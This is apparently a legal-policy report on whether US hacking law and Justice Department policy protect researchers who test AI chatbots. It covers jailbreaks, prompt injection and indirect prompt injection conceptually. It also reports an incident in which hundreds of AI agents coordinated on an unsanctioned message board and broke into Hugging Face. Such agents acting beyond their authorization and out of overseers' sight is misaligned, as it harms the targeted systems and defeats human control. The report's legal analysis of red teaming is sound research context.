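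Testing a chatbot that works without an account carries much less risk. LinkedIn had told hiQ to stop scraping its site, but the judges still thought the CFAA probably did not apply to LinkedIn's public pages. A researcher whose account has been suspended could use the same reasoning to defend testing the free version without logging in. However, companies often give logged-out visitors a weaker model, so the results may not apply to the model the researcher set out to study.

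### Is a jailbreak a break-in?

The test in *Van Buren* is whether an area of a computer is off limits, but a chatbot does not divide neatly into areas. Kilovaty's broad reading treats a model's safeguards as access barriers that a jailbreak prompt gets past. On the narrow reading, the researcher already has access to the only area involved, and the biased answer was not stored in a restricted file.

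The type of prompt may decide which reading is more convincing. *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, by Siva Kumar, Albert and Penney, examines different types of prompt injection, a broad term for inputs that make a model disregard its instructions. The three also worked on *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, which correctly predicted in 2020 that the Supreme Court would read the CFAA narrowly in *Van Buren*. The narrow reading protects a prompt that produces a biased answer better than one that reveals the model's hidden instructions, because those instructions exist before anyone asks for them. It gives the least protection to a prompt that retrieves another customer's records, because those are probably in a database the user has no right to enter.

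That last kind of prompt resembles SQL injection, an old technique of typing database commands into a web form to make the database return or change records. *Ignore Prior Instructions*, an article in the Cornell Policy Review, quotes the legal scholar Orin Kerr's view that SQL injections are "unauthorized and illegal" because they violate shared norms about how to access information on a server. Both techniques misuse a text box that the owner invited people to use. But it is much harder to say which prompts violate a shared norm, because a chatbot's developer invites people to type almost anything, whereas a search form has a narrow purpose.

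The narrow reading also fails to cover some dangerous conduct. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that someone else's AI assistant reads and follows. *Ignore Prior Instructions* argues that on a strict reading of *Van Buren*, the attack can succeed without anyone exceeding their authorized access, because the assistant is allowed to open the files and the attacker never enters the computer. The CFAA's separate ban on sending commands that intentionally cause damage would cover some of these attacks, but stealing a document may cause no damage.

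This gap could hurt researchers, because a judge who wants to punish a thief may adopt a broad definition of access that later applies to testers. The rule of lenity, which resolves doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favor, gives judges a reason to reject such a definition. The narrow reading is better for act (a), because the researcher wants to see how the model treats people and nobody else's information leaves the system.

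### Companies that have called probing "hacking"

AI companies have accused people of hacking through prompts, but no court appears to have decided whether a prompt alone can violate the CFAA.

The best-known accusation that someone hacked an AI system by prompting it came in February 2024, when OpenAI asked a judge to dismiss parts of The New York Times's copyright lawsuit. The newspaper had shown that ChatGPT could reproduce its articles almost word for word. OpenAI wrote that the Times had "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products", and that this took tens of thousands of attempts and deceptive prompts that broke its terms of use. The Times's lawyer answered that the newspaper had simply used the products to look for evidence of copying. OpenAI did not bring a CFAA claim, and the accusation seems to have been aimed mainly at the newspaper's evidence. A similar accusation would still worry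 a researcher with no legal department, because red teaming often involves sending a large number of deliberately awkward prompts.

OpenEvidence brought a CFAA claim in its 2025 suit against Pathway Medical. Its complaint also relied on allegedly stolen credentials, which would have made it easier for a judge to avoid the harder question of whether typing a clever prompt counts as unauthorized access. Using someone else's credentials to get past a login is a much more familiar form of it.

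OpenEvidence's lead lawyer, Stephen Broome, argued that the case raised no new legal principles, even if its technical facts were new. According to *Health Tech Startup Alleges Doximity Used Prompt Injection*, he said it was well established that the CFAA protects underlying computer code. That overstates the law, since the act prohibits certain kinds of access and damage and does not protect code as such. Pathway replied that OpenEvidence had itself created Pathway accounts under false pretenses to run its own benchmarks. Companies evidently also test rivals' products without permission, so they have some reason not to ask for too broad a rule.

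Of OpenEvidence's three suits, the one against Doximity is now the likeliest to produce a ruling.

### AI agents and the pressure to widen the act

Critics had long complained that the CFAA was too broad, but in 2026, after AI agents broke into outside systems, many people began to say that it was too narrow.

The Hugging Face intrusion in July was the main cause. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that more than 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had coordinated through an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 carried out the attack, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that the reports on the incident would read like a criminal indictment if "OpenAI employee" replaced "AI agent".

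The CFAA's access offense is difficult to apply here because it requires a person to access a computer intentionally, and nobody at OpenAI told the agents to break in. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Leonard Bailey, who once headed the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, as saying he would not be looking at a CFAA charge under the current law. It also reports a different view from Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, who thinks that after several such incidents a company can no longer say it did not know what its agents might do.

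Causing damage by accident has not always been a defense. In 1988 Robert Morris, a Cornell graduate student, released a self-copying program to show how weak network security was. It spread much faster than he expected and crashed computers around the country. An appeals court upheld his CFAA conviction in 1991 because he had intended the access, even if he had not intended the harm. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026), which also discusses the Morris case, suggests that charges over the recent intrusions are less likely because they did little real damage. A researcher who deliberately sends an agent into a system without permission is closer to Morris's position than OpenAI was.

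Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want to rewrite the act. Their AI Agent Accountability Act would make both operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, as Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports. 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a Taiwanese news report, describes the main terms:

- An operator would be liable for knowing that an agent would recklessly cause hacking damage or loss.
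- A developer would be liable for failing to take reasonable precautions when it knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking.
- The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases.

A researcher who runs an agent to probe a chatbot would probably be the agent's operator, and one who builds or modifies an agent might also be its developer. The standard for developers is more worrying, because someone who publishes evidence that their modified agent can break into computers has also documented that they knew about the danger. None of the terms 葉 describes is an exception for research, and the bill should have one.

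The bill could also help researchers by giving developers a stronger reason to have their agents tested, but its prospects are uncertain. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) notes that Hawley's call for new AI rules puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House. Bailey doubts that changing the law would help, because statutes like the CFAA are supposed to be neutral about technology.

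Judges could widen the act without Congress, but they have so far declined to do so for AI agents. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*, the institute and the ACLU had urged the Ninth Circuit to reject Amazon's broader reading. The judges stressed that they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", so a case about an agent that runs on its developer's own servers could be decided differently.

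### How much protection precedent gives

A court ruling that narrows the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) limits companies' lawsuits as well as criminal prosecutions, because both rely on the same offenses. The Justice Department's 2022 policy on charging researchers cannot limit private lawsuits. How widely a ruling applies depends on which court issued it.

| Ruling | Who must follow it | Effect on researchers |
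|---|---|---|
| *Van Buren* (Supreme Court, 2021) | All courts | A forbidden purpose does not make permitted access a crime |
| *Durenleau* (Third Circuit, 2025) | Federal courts in three eastern states | Current employees do not violate the act just by breaking workplace policies |
| *hiQ* (Ninth Circuit, 2022) | Federal courts in nine western states | Collecting public pages is probably not hacking |
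| *Power Ventures* (Ninth Circuit, 2016) | The same western courts | Continuing after a clear ban is unauthorized |
| *Sandvig* (trial court, 2020) | No other court | Fake accounts that only break a site's terms do not violate the act |

The Ninth Circuit matters most for AI testing because several of the largest developers are in California and their terms commonly send disputes to courts there. A researcher in Boston may therefore be protected by *hiQ* but also exposed to liability under *Power Ventures*.

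*Van Buren* itself is very durable. It does not expire, no president can withdraw it, and the Supreme Court is especially reluctant to overturn its own interpretations of statutes because Congress can amend the text. If Congress widened the CFAA, the Constitution would prevent prosecutors from applying the new crime to earlier tests. Due process also limits judges' power to punish earlier conduct under an unexpectedly broad new reading of a criminal law. Private suits are less predictable because a court could apply a new interpretation to prompts sent before the ruling, as it could under Section 1201.

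The protection is weaker where the Supreme Court has not ruled. Lower courts decide only the questions raised in the cases before them, and companies can drop or settle a case before the court rules, as OpenEvidence did twice. A researcher who wants certainty before testing could sue first, as the *Sandvig* plaintiffs did, but would have to persuade a judge that the threat of prosecution was real. They would also need a lawyer willing to work on the case for years. Even if they won on every point, the developer could still close their account and sue for breach of contract.

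## Justice Department guidance on charging researchers

Judges interpret the CFAA, and federal prosecutors choose which violations to charge. Since May 2022, the Justice Department has told prosecutors to decline cases against good-faith security researchers, including those who never asked the computer's owner for permission. The policy has stayed in place through one change of president, but it is among the easiest protections for the government to withdraw. It also protects someone who tests a chatbot for bias less than someone who tests it for data leaks.

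### The policies of 2014 and 2022

In September 2014 Attorney General Eric Holder gave federal prosecutors eight factors to weigh before bringing CFAA charges, such as the sensitivity of the computer and the harm to the victim, but research was not one of them. On terms of use, the Department of Justice's *Intake and Charging Policy for Computer Crime Matters* (2014) told prosecutors only that a case "may not be warranted" if the person had done nothing more than break a website's rules.

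The memo stayed out of public view for two years, until the department filed it in court in October 2016 while asking a judge to dismiss a suit by researchers who wanted to test hiring websites with fake profiles. The Intercept's *Justice Department Releases Guidelines on Controversial Anti-Hacking Law* (2016) reports that Nate Cardozo, a lawyer at EFF, complained that month that nobody had ever known what "authorization" means, and the memo didn't settle the question. In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court majority noted that saying prosecution "may not be warranted" does not forbid it.

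On May 19, 2022, the department replaced the memo with a new section of the Justice Manual, its internal instructions to federal prosecutors.

| | 2014 memo | 2022 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Good-faith security research | Not mentioned | Prosecutors should decline the case |
| Breaking a public website's terms | Charges "may not be warranted" | No charge for exceeding authorized access on that basis alone |
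| Consulting the department's computer crime section | Required before charging | Required before charging |
| Charging against that section's advice | No special rule | Prosecutors must inform the deputy attorney general, and sometimes need approval |
| Publication | Two years later | Same day |
| Rights for defendants | None | None |

The 2022 revision also dropped a passage that had helped researchers. The 2014 memo had told prosecutors that a case might not be worth bringing if the information was already public or had little value.

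### What counts as good-faith security research

The department took its definition from the copyright exemption for security research, citing page 258 of the Register's recommendation. The Register had recommended the new exemption seven months earlier, and the department had helped to improve it. Rapid7 (2021), a security company, thinks its campaign to remove the condition that researchers obey all other laws would probably have failed without the department's support.

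The Justice Department's policy, Justice Manual section 9-48.000, still differs from the exemption in two ways that matter to AI testers. It doesn't require that the device be lawfully acquired or that the owner give permission, whereas the exemption requires one or the other. It also refers to "online services" in addition to devices and machines, so it can cover a test of a chatbot on the developer's own servers.

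Suppose that a researcher wants to know whether a chatbot leaks customers' records. They open two accounts, store an invented address in one and try to extract it from the other. Each part of the definition affects how they should run the project:

- **Conduct and intent.** The available evidence must show that the work was good-faith security research and that the researcher intended it to be. A written plan, dated before the test, would help a great deal.
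- **Purpose.** The researcher must access the computer "solely" to test, investigate or correct a security flaw or vulnerability in good faith. A second motive, such as collecting a competitor's data, could disqualify the whole project.
- **Avoiding harm.** The researcher must work in a way "designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public". The word "designed" should protect a careful person who has an accident. Using an invented address is good design, because a successful test exposes nobody.
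- **Use of the results.** The researcher must use the findings "primarily" to make that type of product or its users safer. This leaves room for publishing a paper and getting credit for it. The policy doesn't require a report to the developer, though a prosecutor would surely ask why there wasn't one.

The harm clause concerns individuals and the public, so embarrassing a company should not by itself disqualify the research.

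The policy excludes people who look for flaws in order to extort the owner, for example by threatening to publish a flaw unless the developer pays. Collecting a reward that the developer advertises is not extortion. It is less clear whether the policy covers a researcher who withholds the details while asking what the company might pay. Sending the full report before asking removes most of the risk.

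### Why testing for bias may not qualify

The purpose clause is the problem for trustworthiness research because it requires the researcher to be investigating a security flaw or vulnerability. When a chatbot gives a biased score or false medical advice, nobody has entered or damaged a system, and no data has leaked. The definition mentions "safety" only in the clause on how the researcher uses the results, which doesn't remove this requirement.

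A defense lawyer could argue, as NTIA did, that a tendency to discriminate is a security flaw. The Register of Copyrights left that question undecided. Adding a quick test for leaks to a study of bias wouldn't bring the study under the policy, because the purpose must be "solely" security research.

A broader copyright exemption in 2027 would not automatically help researchers, because the department's charging policy quotes a definition from October 2021 that would not change. The policy would also keep this wording if the exemption lapsed, so it would still protect security researchers.

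A bias researcher who falls outside the definition does not automatically face charges. Prosecutors would weigh the seven remaining factors, most of which favor someone who has taken no sensitive data and hurt nobody. But one factor is deterrence, and prosecutors may see a greater need for it when a case involves a "novel or sophisticated technique", which could describe jailbreak prompts.

### Terms of use, bans and the five acts

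The policy's limits on terms-of-use cases are more useful to the university researcher in the running case, because they apply regardless of the test's purpose. Jones Day's *Department of Justice Significantly Revises Policy on Charging CFAA Violations* (2022) treats them as one of the revision's two main changes.

To charge someone with exceeding authorized access, prosecutors must show that code or configuration divides the computer into areas, such as files or user accounts, and that the person entered an area despite knowing the facts that made it off limits. Prosecutors may not rely solely on a breach of the terms of a web service open to the general public, which under the policy expressly includes services that let people register without human approval. That description fits most chatbots, but it fits less well when a developer vets each applicant before granting access to a more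 powerful model.

Jailbreak prompts, act (a), look fairly safe under the policy because prosecutors must prove more than misuse of a service the person was allowed to use, and a content filter does not obviously divide the computer into permitted and prohibited areas. A prompt that retrieves another customer's records is riskier because the policy gives entering someone else's account as an example of conduct prosecutors can charge.

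Act (b), opening a second account after a suspension, is much riskier. The department will not argue that breaking a rule automatically ended a person's permission, and it will not charge someone solely for creating fictional accounts on hiring websites. But it treats people as unauthorized once the owner has "expressly" withdrawn permission, for example through a cease-and-desist letter that they received and understood. An automated suspension notice might be too vague to count, but one that read "you may not use our services again" would probably be clear enough.

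For act (c), exceeding the rate limit, the relevant offense may be intentional damage. The policy's special limits on access charges do not apply to that offense, so only the general factors apply, and the security research factor would not help someone measuring bias.

The policy covers only the CFAA, so it does not protect act (d), breaking the encryption on the application, from charges under Section 1201. A prosecutor who thought false sign-up details amounted to fraud could likewise use a fraud statute without going through this policy.

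### The duty to consult

Since 2014, local federal prosecutors have had to consult the Computer Crime and Intellectual Property Section in Washington before bringing any CFAA charge. Under a 2022 change, if the section recommends in writing against a charge and invokes the relevant paragraph, the local office must inform the deputy attorney general before going ahead, and must also get the deputy attorney general's approval if the charge is for exceeding authorized access.

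This may protect researchers more reliably than the definition does, because specialists who know what security research looks like see the case before a grand jury does. It also gives a defense lawyer someone to write to. But act (b) would probably lead to a charge of access without authorization, for which the local office has to give notice but does not need approval.

The guidance also offers little protection before the charging decision. Consulting a specialist during the investigation is only "best practice", and agents who fear that evidence will disappear can act before doing so. A researcher who is never charged could still be without seized laptops for months.

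### The AI guidance that has not appeared

Nicole Argentieri, who then headed the department's Criminal Division, went well beyond the charging policy in a 2024 speech. She said AI red teaming can "help protect against discrimination, bias, and other harmful outcomes" (*Principal Deputy Assistant Attorney General Nicole M. Argentieri Delivers Remarks*). She wanted the government to encourage such research when people do it in good faith and in the public interest. She also backed her computer crime section's request that the Copyright Office clarify whether its security exemption covered research into bias.

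A defendant could quote the speech as evidence that the department values this work. A prosecutor could reply that asking for the definition to be clarified suggests it is unclear. Argentieri also qualified her statement, saying that "much of" this research "can be lawful".

Argentieri's main promise was to revise the department's 2017 framework for vulnerability disclosure programs, through which organizations invite outsiders to report flaws. The 2017 version explains how an organization can describe the testing it permits. Someone who stays within that description has authorization, which makes a CFAA violation much less likely. The revision would cover AI systems and problems under intellectual property law. Federal News Network's *DoJ revising vulnerability disclosure framework to encourage AI red teaming* connected it with that year's open letter calling for a safe harbor. Argentieri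 said officials would ask researchers and companies about their worries over criminal law.

More than two years later, the department does not appear to have published the revision. Even if it had, a framework for companies that choose to invite testing would not have protected people a company had turned away. CyberScoop reported in January 2026 that HackerOne had drawn up its own framework, intended to do for AI safety research what the 2022 policy did for security research. HackerOne can persuade companies to adopt the framework but has no authority over prosecutors.

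On December 3, 2026, Todd Blanche, now attorney general, gave prosecutors new guidance on how to judge companies' controls over AI, which the administration officially calls "Super Intelligence". In the department's announcement, Stephen Weiss, an official, urged companies and others to "welcome independent testing" (Department of Justice, 2026), but companies may ignore this advice. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the guidance creates no new legal obligations and requires no particular testing method. The announcement offers no legal protection to researchers who test without an invitation.

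The guidance may make researchers easier to prosecute. According to Robinson (2026, *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI*), prosecutors will ask whether a company acted reasonably in choosing an AI provider that stores no prompts or outputs. Companies that respond by keeping more records will also have more evidence of what outside testers typed.

### Whether the policy still stands

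As of December 2026, the 2022 policy appears to be in force and unchanged in substance since before January 2025. In May 2026 the department's website still carried it, labeled "updated May 2022". The wording matched the original except for the date format and a reference to other Justice Manual sections in the paragraph on national security. In October Johnson quoted, as the department's current rule, the policy's requirement that prosecutors prove a defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized.

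The Justice Department's policy on charging researchers is in the Justice Manual. The 2022 press release announcing the policy has a banner warning that the release is archived and may be outdated, which readers may mistake for a warning about the policy.

Someone changed the cross-reference but left "May 2022" at the bottom of the section, so the label does not prove that the text dates from then. Researchers who rely on the policy should therefore save a dated copy when they begin testing.

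### A promise nobody can enforce

The policy's last paragraph states that it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States. A defendant who plainly met the definition could raise the policy with the prosecutor, the prosecutor's supervisors and the computer crime section. If they all still insisted on going ahead, a judge would almost certainly not dismiss the charge for breach of the policy.

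In *United States v. Caceres* (1979), the Supreme Court allowed prosecutors to use recordings that tax agents had made in violation of their agency's procedures. The Department of Justice cited the case in its 2017 disclosure framework to support the point that the framework gives researchers no enforceable rights.

The policy also does not bind anyone outside the department. Krebs on Security's *What Counts as "Good Faith Security Research?"* (2022) reported that lawyers were still advising researchers to be careful, partly because companies could still sue them. State prosecutors can also bring charges under state hacking laws. In October 2021, Missouri's governor called for the prosecution of a newspaper reporter who had found teachers' Social Security numbers in the code of a state website. The county prosecutor declined to bring charges the following February, but a federal policy could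 not have prevented them.

The department can also change the policy quickly. Agencies normally have to invite public comment before they adopt a binding rule, but general statements of policy are exempt. Both the 2014 and 2022 versions took effect on the day they were issued. In January 2018 Attorney General Jeff Sessions used a one-page memo to withdraw, effective immediately, 2013 guidance that had discouraged federal marijuana cases in states where the drug was legal. That withdrawal was public, but the department can keep a charging policy private for years, as it did with the 2014 memo.

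Withdrawing the guidance would also affect research done before the withdrawal. Suppose the researcher who tests for leaks does the work on March 10, 2026, after the developer has told them by letter to stop. They find a flaw, report it and harm nobody.

| Date | Event | Could federal prosecutors bring a CFAA charge? |
|---|---|---|
| March 10, 2026 | Researcher runs the test | The law may allow it, but policy tells them to decline |
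| January 20, 2029 | A president takes office | Same, until someone changes the policy |
| June 1, 2029 | Attorney general withdraws the policy | Yes |
| March 2031 | Five-year limit expires | No |

The researcher would be exposed to prosecution for about 21 months after the withdrawal. The constitutional ban on retroactive criminal laws would not help, because the CFAA itself would not have changed since 2026. Prosecutors apply the charging policy in force when they make the decision, not the one in force when the researcher ran the test. This helped researchers in 2022, when the new policy covered undecided cases about earlier conduct.

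A charge in this example is still unlikely. The prosecutor would have to use evidence more than three years old to persuade a jury to convict someone who had found a leak and reported it to the developer for free. But even a small chance of a federal indictment is a serious risk to take for a research paper.

### Relying on what officials said

The researcher could try a defense known as entrapment by estoppel, which protects people whom the government misled about the law. It is based on due process, and the Supreme Court has accepted versions of it three times:

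- In *Raley v. Ohio* (1959), a state commission told witnesses that they could refuse to answer its questions. The state then prosecuted them for refusing.
- In *Cox v. Louisiana* (1965), police officers let demonstrators gather across the street from a courthouse, and the state convicted their leader of demonstrating too close to it.
- In *United States v. Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical Corp.* (1973), a company accused of polluting a river was entitled to argue that an agency's published regulations had misled it about what the law prohibited.

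Under the Ninth Circuit's test in *United States v. Batterjee* (2004), an official with the authority to give the advice must have known all the relevant facts and affirmatively told the defendant that the conduct was permissible. The defendant must also have reasonably relied on that advice.

The researcher could prove actual reliance with the saved copy of the policy and the written plan. The other parts of the defense are much harder to prove. No official knew the facts of this particular test. More importantly, the policy is an instruction to prosecutors not to charge such conduct, which implies that some of it may be a crime, and it does not assure researchers that the conduct is legal. Reliance is also hard to call reasonable when the policy includes a warning not to rely on it for rights. Judges have rejected this defense from medical marijuana suppliers who cited the department's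 2009 memo on that subject, which had similar warnings.

The estoppel defense would be stronger for someone accused only of breaking terms of use. On that subject, the policy comes closer to interpreting the statute, because it explains when the department considers a person's permission to have ended. The 1973 case is a better precedent for that kind of published interpretation. But that defendant would already have a good argument under *Van Buren* and would hardly need estoppel.

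A letter from the department to an individual researcher would protect that researcher far better than the general policy does. The department already has a procedure for issuing such letters under the law against bribing foreign officials. A company describes a planned transaction, and a favorable opinion creates a presumption that the transaction is legal. A similar procedure for AI testing would satisfy most of the Ninth Circuit's conditions, because an official would know the facts before answering. It would be slow, and few researchers would want to describe every experiment to prosecutors, but the wait could be worthwhile for a large project that is likely to provoke a developer.

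### Prosecutions before and after 2022

When the department announced the policy, Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco said that it had "never been interested" in prosecuting good-faith security research. Morrison Foerster's *Justice Department Revises Cyber Crime Charging Policy to Shield Good-Faith Security Research* describes the policy as formalizing a longstanding informal position. If they are right, the policy changed few charging decisions.

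Federal prosecutors have charged at least one person under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for disclosing a security flaw. In 2000, Bret McDanel, a former employee of an email company, warned its customers about a flaw that exposed their messages. He was convicted and served 16 months in prison. The government later told the appeals court that the conviction had been a mistake.

It isn't clear that the 2022 policy would have protected Andrew Auernheimer. In 2010 he and an associate collected about 114,000 email addresses of iPad owners from an AT&T website that did not ask for a password, and he gave them to the news site Gawker. A court sentenced him to 41 months in prison, but the Third Circuit threw out the conviction in April 2014 because prosecutors had tried him in the wrong state. CyberScoop cited the case in 2016 as an example of how the CFAA could be used against a researcher who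 reveals data that is already exposed. Under the 2022 policy, a prosecutor could still have argued that he cared more about publicity than about protecting iPad owners, and that giving their addresses to Gawker was not designed to avoid harm.

No well-known federal case since May 2022 seems to involve someone who clearly met the policy's definition. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the policy protects researchers, because such cases were already rare before 2022 and the department does not normally announce decisions not to charge.

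In February 2024 federal prosecutors in Florida indicted the journalist Timothy Burke over unaired Fox News footage, accusing him of using login details without permission to find the video feeds. His lawyers said that the login details and the feeds were publicly available on the internet. The indictment shows that the 2022 policy does not stop prosecutors from bringing cases in which authorization is disputed. Burke could not easily claim the policy's protection for security research because he was looking for news, not security flaws. A professor looking for discrimination would have the same difficulty.

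The policy is probably more useful to people who never deal with a prosecutor than to those who do. Before 2022, the department's guidance did not mention research. A university lawyer deciding whether to approve a project can now compare the research plan with a published definition. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ’s Revised Prosecutorial Guidelines* (2022) welcomed that clarity for security professionals. A cautious university may approve a study of leaks on that basis. For a study of bias, its lawyer would have to rely on the passages about terms of use, and could offer little reassurance once the developer had told the researcher to stop.

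## Executive orders and presidential memoranda

A president could order the Justice Department to stop charging people who test AI systems for bias, but could not stop a developer from suing them, because the CFAA and Section 1201 are acts of Congress that give companies their own right to sue. No president appears to have issued an order protecting AI researchers. Three directives issued since 2023 offer some evidence of what such an order could achieve and how long it might last.

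### What a president can order

An executive order is mainly an instruction to federal officials, and it must rest on a power that the Constitution or Congress has given the president. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court blocked President Truman's seizure of steel mills because neither had given him that power. An order therefore cannot repeal the CFAA, add a research exception to it or cancel a developer's claim for damages. It also cannot grant an exemption from Section 1201, because Congress gave that job to the Librarian of Congress. An order alone cannot override a state's hacking law.

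Presidents have much more control over what officials do. They can tell the attorney general which crimes to prioritize, and they can tell agencies what to publish, fund and buy.

A presidential memorandum can have the same legal force as an executive order. The main difference is that executive orders normally appear in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, while a memorandum need not, and parts of it can be secret. Mayer Brown's *Presidential Memorandum Authorizes Vetted Private Companies to Conduct Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026) notes that the memorandum of August 2026 has a classified annex. Researchers cannot plan around protections in a secret section because they are not allowed to read them.

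The next president can revoke an executive order or a presidential memorandum with a signature. Both usually end with a clause stating that they create no "right or benefit" that anyone can enforce in court. All three directives discussed here have this clause, and it rules out rights against "any other person" as well as the government. A researcher therefore could not use any of them to force a developer to drop a lawsuit.

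### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on October 30, 2023. The order defined AI red teaming as structured testing for "flaws and vulnerabilities", such as "harmful or discriminatory outputs". That definition suits a researcher who measures bias far better than the Justice Department's charging policy, which requires a security flaw.

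But the definition did not protect anyone. It described red teaming as something that people often do "in collaboration with developers of AI", and the duties that went with it fell on agencies and developers:

- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards, had 270 days to produce guidelines to help developers run red-team tests.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to start making developers of the most powerful models report their test results and what they had done in response. Until the department set its own threshold, this applied mainly to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.
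- Until NIST finished its guidelines, those reports had to include any tests of whether a model made it easier to obtain biological weapons, could find and exploit software flaws, or might copy itself.
- The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, had 150 days to issue guidance on agencies' own use of AI. It had to include recommendations on external testing and on checking vendors' claims independently.

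An outside researcher could benefit from the last of these if an agency hired them to test a product, since they would then probably have permission. The provisions on red teaming did not help anyone who tested a chatbot without permission. They included no instruction to prosecutors to decline such cases and no request that developers leave researchers' accounts open.

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, so it lasted just under 15 months. The revocation is one line in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which ended 78 Biden administration actions by Holland & Knight's count (2025). The revocation needed no vote in Congress, and the president reported it to the House eight weeks later in a letter reproduced in the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025).

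If the order had told prosecutors not to charge good-faith researchers under the CFAA, someone who ran a test on the day Biden signed it would have been protected for almost 15 months. For the remaining 45 months or so of the five-year limit on prosecution, whether they were charged would have depended on the administration that revoked the order.

Revoking an order does not automatically withdraw everything agencies did under it. Trump told two White House policy directors to review that work and rescind, replace or amend it "as appropriate". A second order, three days later, called for a review of the AI measures in particular, with mixed results.

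| Product of Executive Order 14110 | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| NIST's guide to managing the risks of generative AI (July 2024) | Survived as voluntary guidance |
| NIST's draft guide to preventing misuse of powerful models (July 2024) | Second draft in January 2025, days before the revocation; apparently never finished |
| OMB's rules for agencies' use of AI (March 2024) | Replaced in April 2025 by rules that still require testing of high-impact systems |
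| Commerce Department rule on reporting test results (September 2024) | Proposed but not adopted before the revocation |

NIST's finished guide was the easiest to keep because nobody has to follow it and NIST can publish technical advice without a presidential order. The reporting rule would have been binding on companies, and it had the least chance of surviving. The draft on misuse would have helped independent researchers most because it recommended that developers offer safe harbors for outside safety research, though even a final version would only have been advice.

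### The 2026 testing framework

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which set up a process for the government to examine the most powerful models early. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their hacking ability. A developer can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government select together. The order states that nothing in the section creating this process authorizes a mandatory licensing system.

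*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that officials finished the detailed framework by its August 1 deadline, but the White House has kept it secret. According to people briefed on it, the framework covers only closed models, which the public cannot download (Axios, *Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026). Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review. The model stays in a high-security environment, and detailed logs record who uses it.

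The framework therefore allows government reviewers, and afterwards the trusted partners, to test a model. Both groups have the developer's agreement, which gives them the authorization the CFAA requires, so they do not need immunity. The published order gives no one else permission to test.

An independent researcher could in theory become a trusted partner. But under the order, partners' early access is meant to promote "secure innovation" and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, which seems to fit a bank or an electricity company better than a professor measuring bias. The government's tests also concern hacking, so the framework would not obviously cover the professor's subject even if the professor became a partner.

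Outsiders cannot check any of this against the framework's text, which was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. On August 4, officials went through the framework with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) warned that researchers outside the process would have to guess how it worked.

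The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act for records on the framework, the identity of the trusted partners and the legal authority for the arrangement. On October 30 the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, including a seven-page document dated July 31, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" (Bot Mutiny, *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework*, 2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government refused despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September.

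Even if those seven pages contained a promise to independent researchers, it would be of little use to them, because researchers must know what the government said before they can rely on it and raise that reliance as a defense.

The published order offers outsiders two small benefits, neither of which is legal protection. Officials may share their classified assessments with researchers "as appropriate", and OMB had to look for grant money for applicants developing AI that detects vulnerabilities.

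Another part of the order, section 4, may increase the risk to researchers. It tells the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to access or damage a computer illegally, with no exception for research. It does not make any new conduct illegal, and the Justice Department's charging policy still applies. But the section also names the federal laws on wire fraud and identity documents, which that policy does not cover.

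In the running case, a university researcher opens a second account after a suspension. If the researcher gives a false name and has an AI agent send the prompts, the project starts to resemble the cases prosecutors have orders to pursue. A wire fraud charge would still be hard to prove, because it requires a scheme to obtain money or property by deception, and the researcher is paying for the account and wants only answers. But the resemblance would give a cautious university lawyer one more reason to object.

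### Private companies and the August 2026 memorandum

On August 12, 2026, Trump signed *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime*, a memorandum that comes much closer to shielding private parties from the CFAA. It creates a program in which American companies break into the computers of foreign criminal groups. Some operations would secretly collect information, and others would disrupt or destroy the groups' systems. Paul Weiss' *White House Establishes Program* links the memorandum to a March 2026 strategy that promised to "unleash the private sector" against hostile networks.

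The memorandum describes the secret collection as access "without authorization from the owner or operator or by exceeding authorized access", which closely follows the wording of the CFAA's main offense. The program therefore tests whether a president can arrange for private companies to lawfully do what the act normally forbids.

An operation goes through five stages:

1. A company passes a vetting process and signs a contract with the Justice Department or the Department of Homeland Security. The department can require a bond of at least $1 million, which the company loses if it breaks the contract.
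2. The company proposes an operation, using information from other businesses or from government agencies.
3. The program's two directors, one from each department, review the proposal. The company may not act without written approval and direction.
4. The company carries out the operation under government supervision. If it finds that it has gone beyond the approved limits, for example by hitting a computer in the United States, it must stop and report this.
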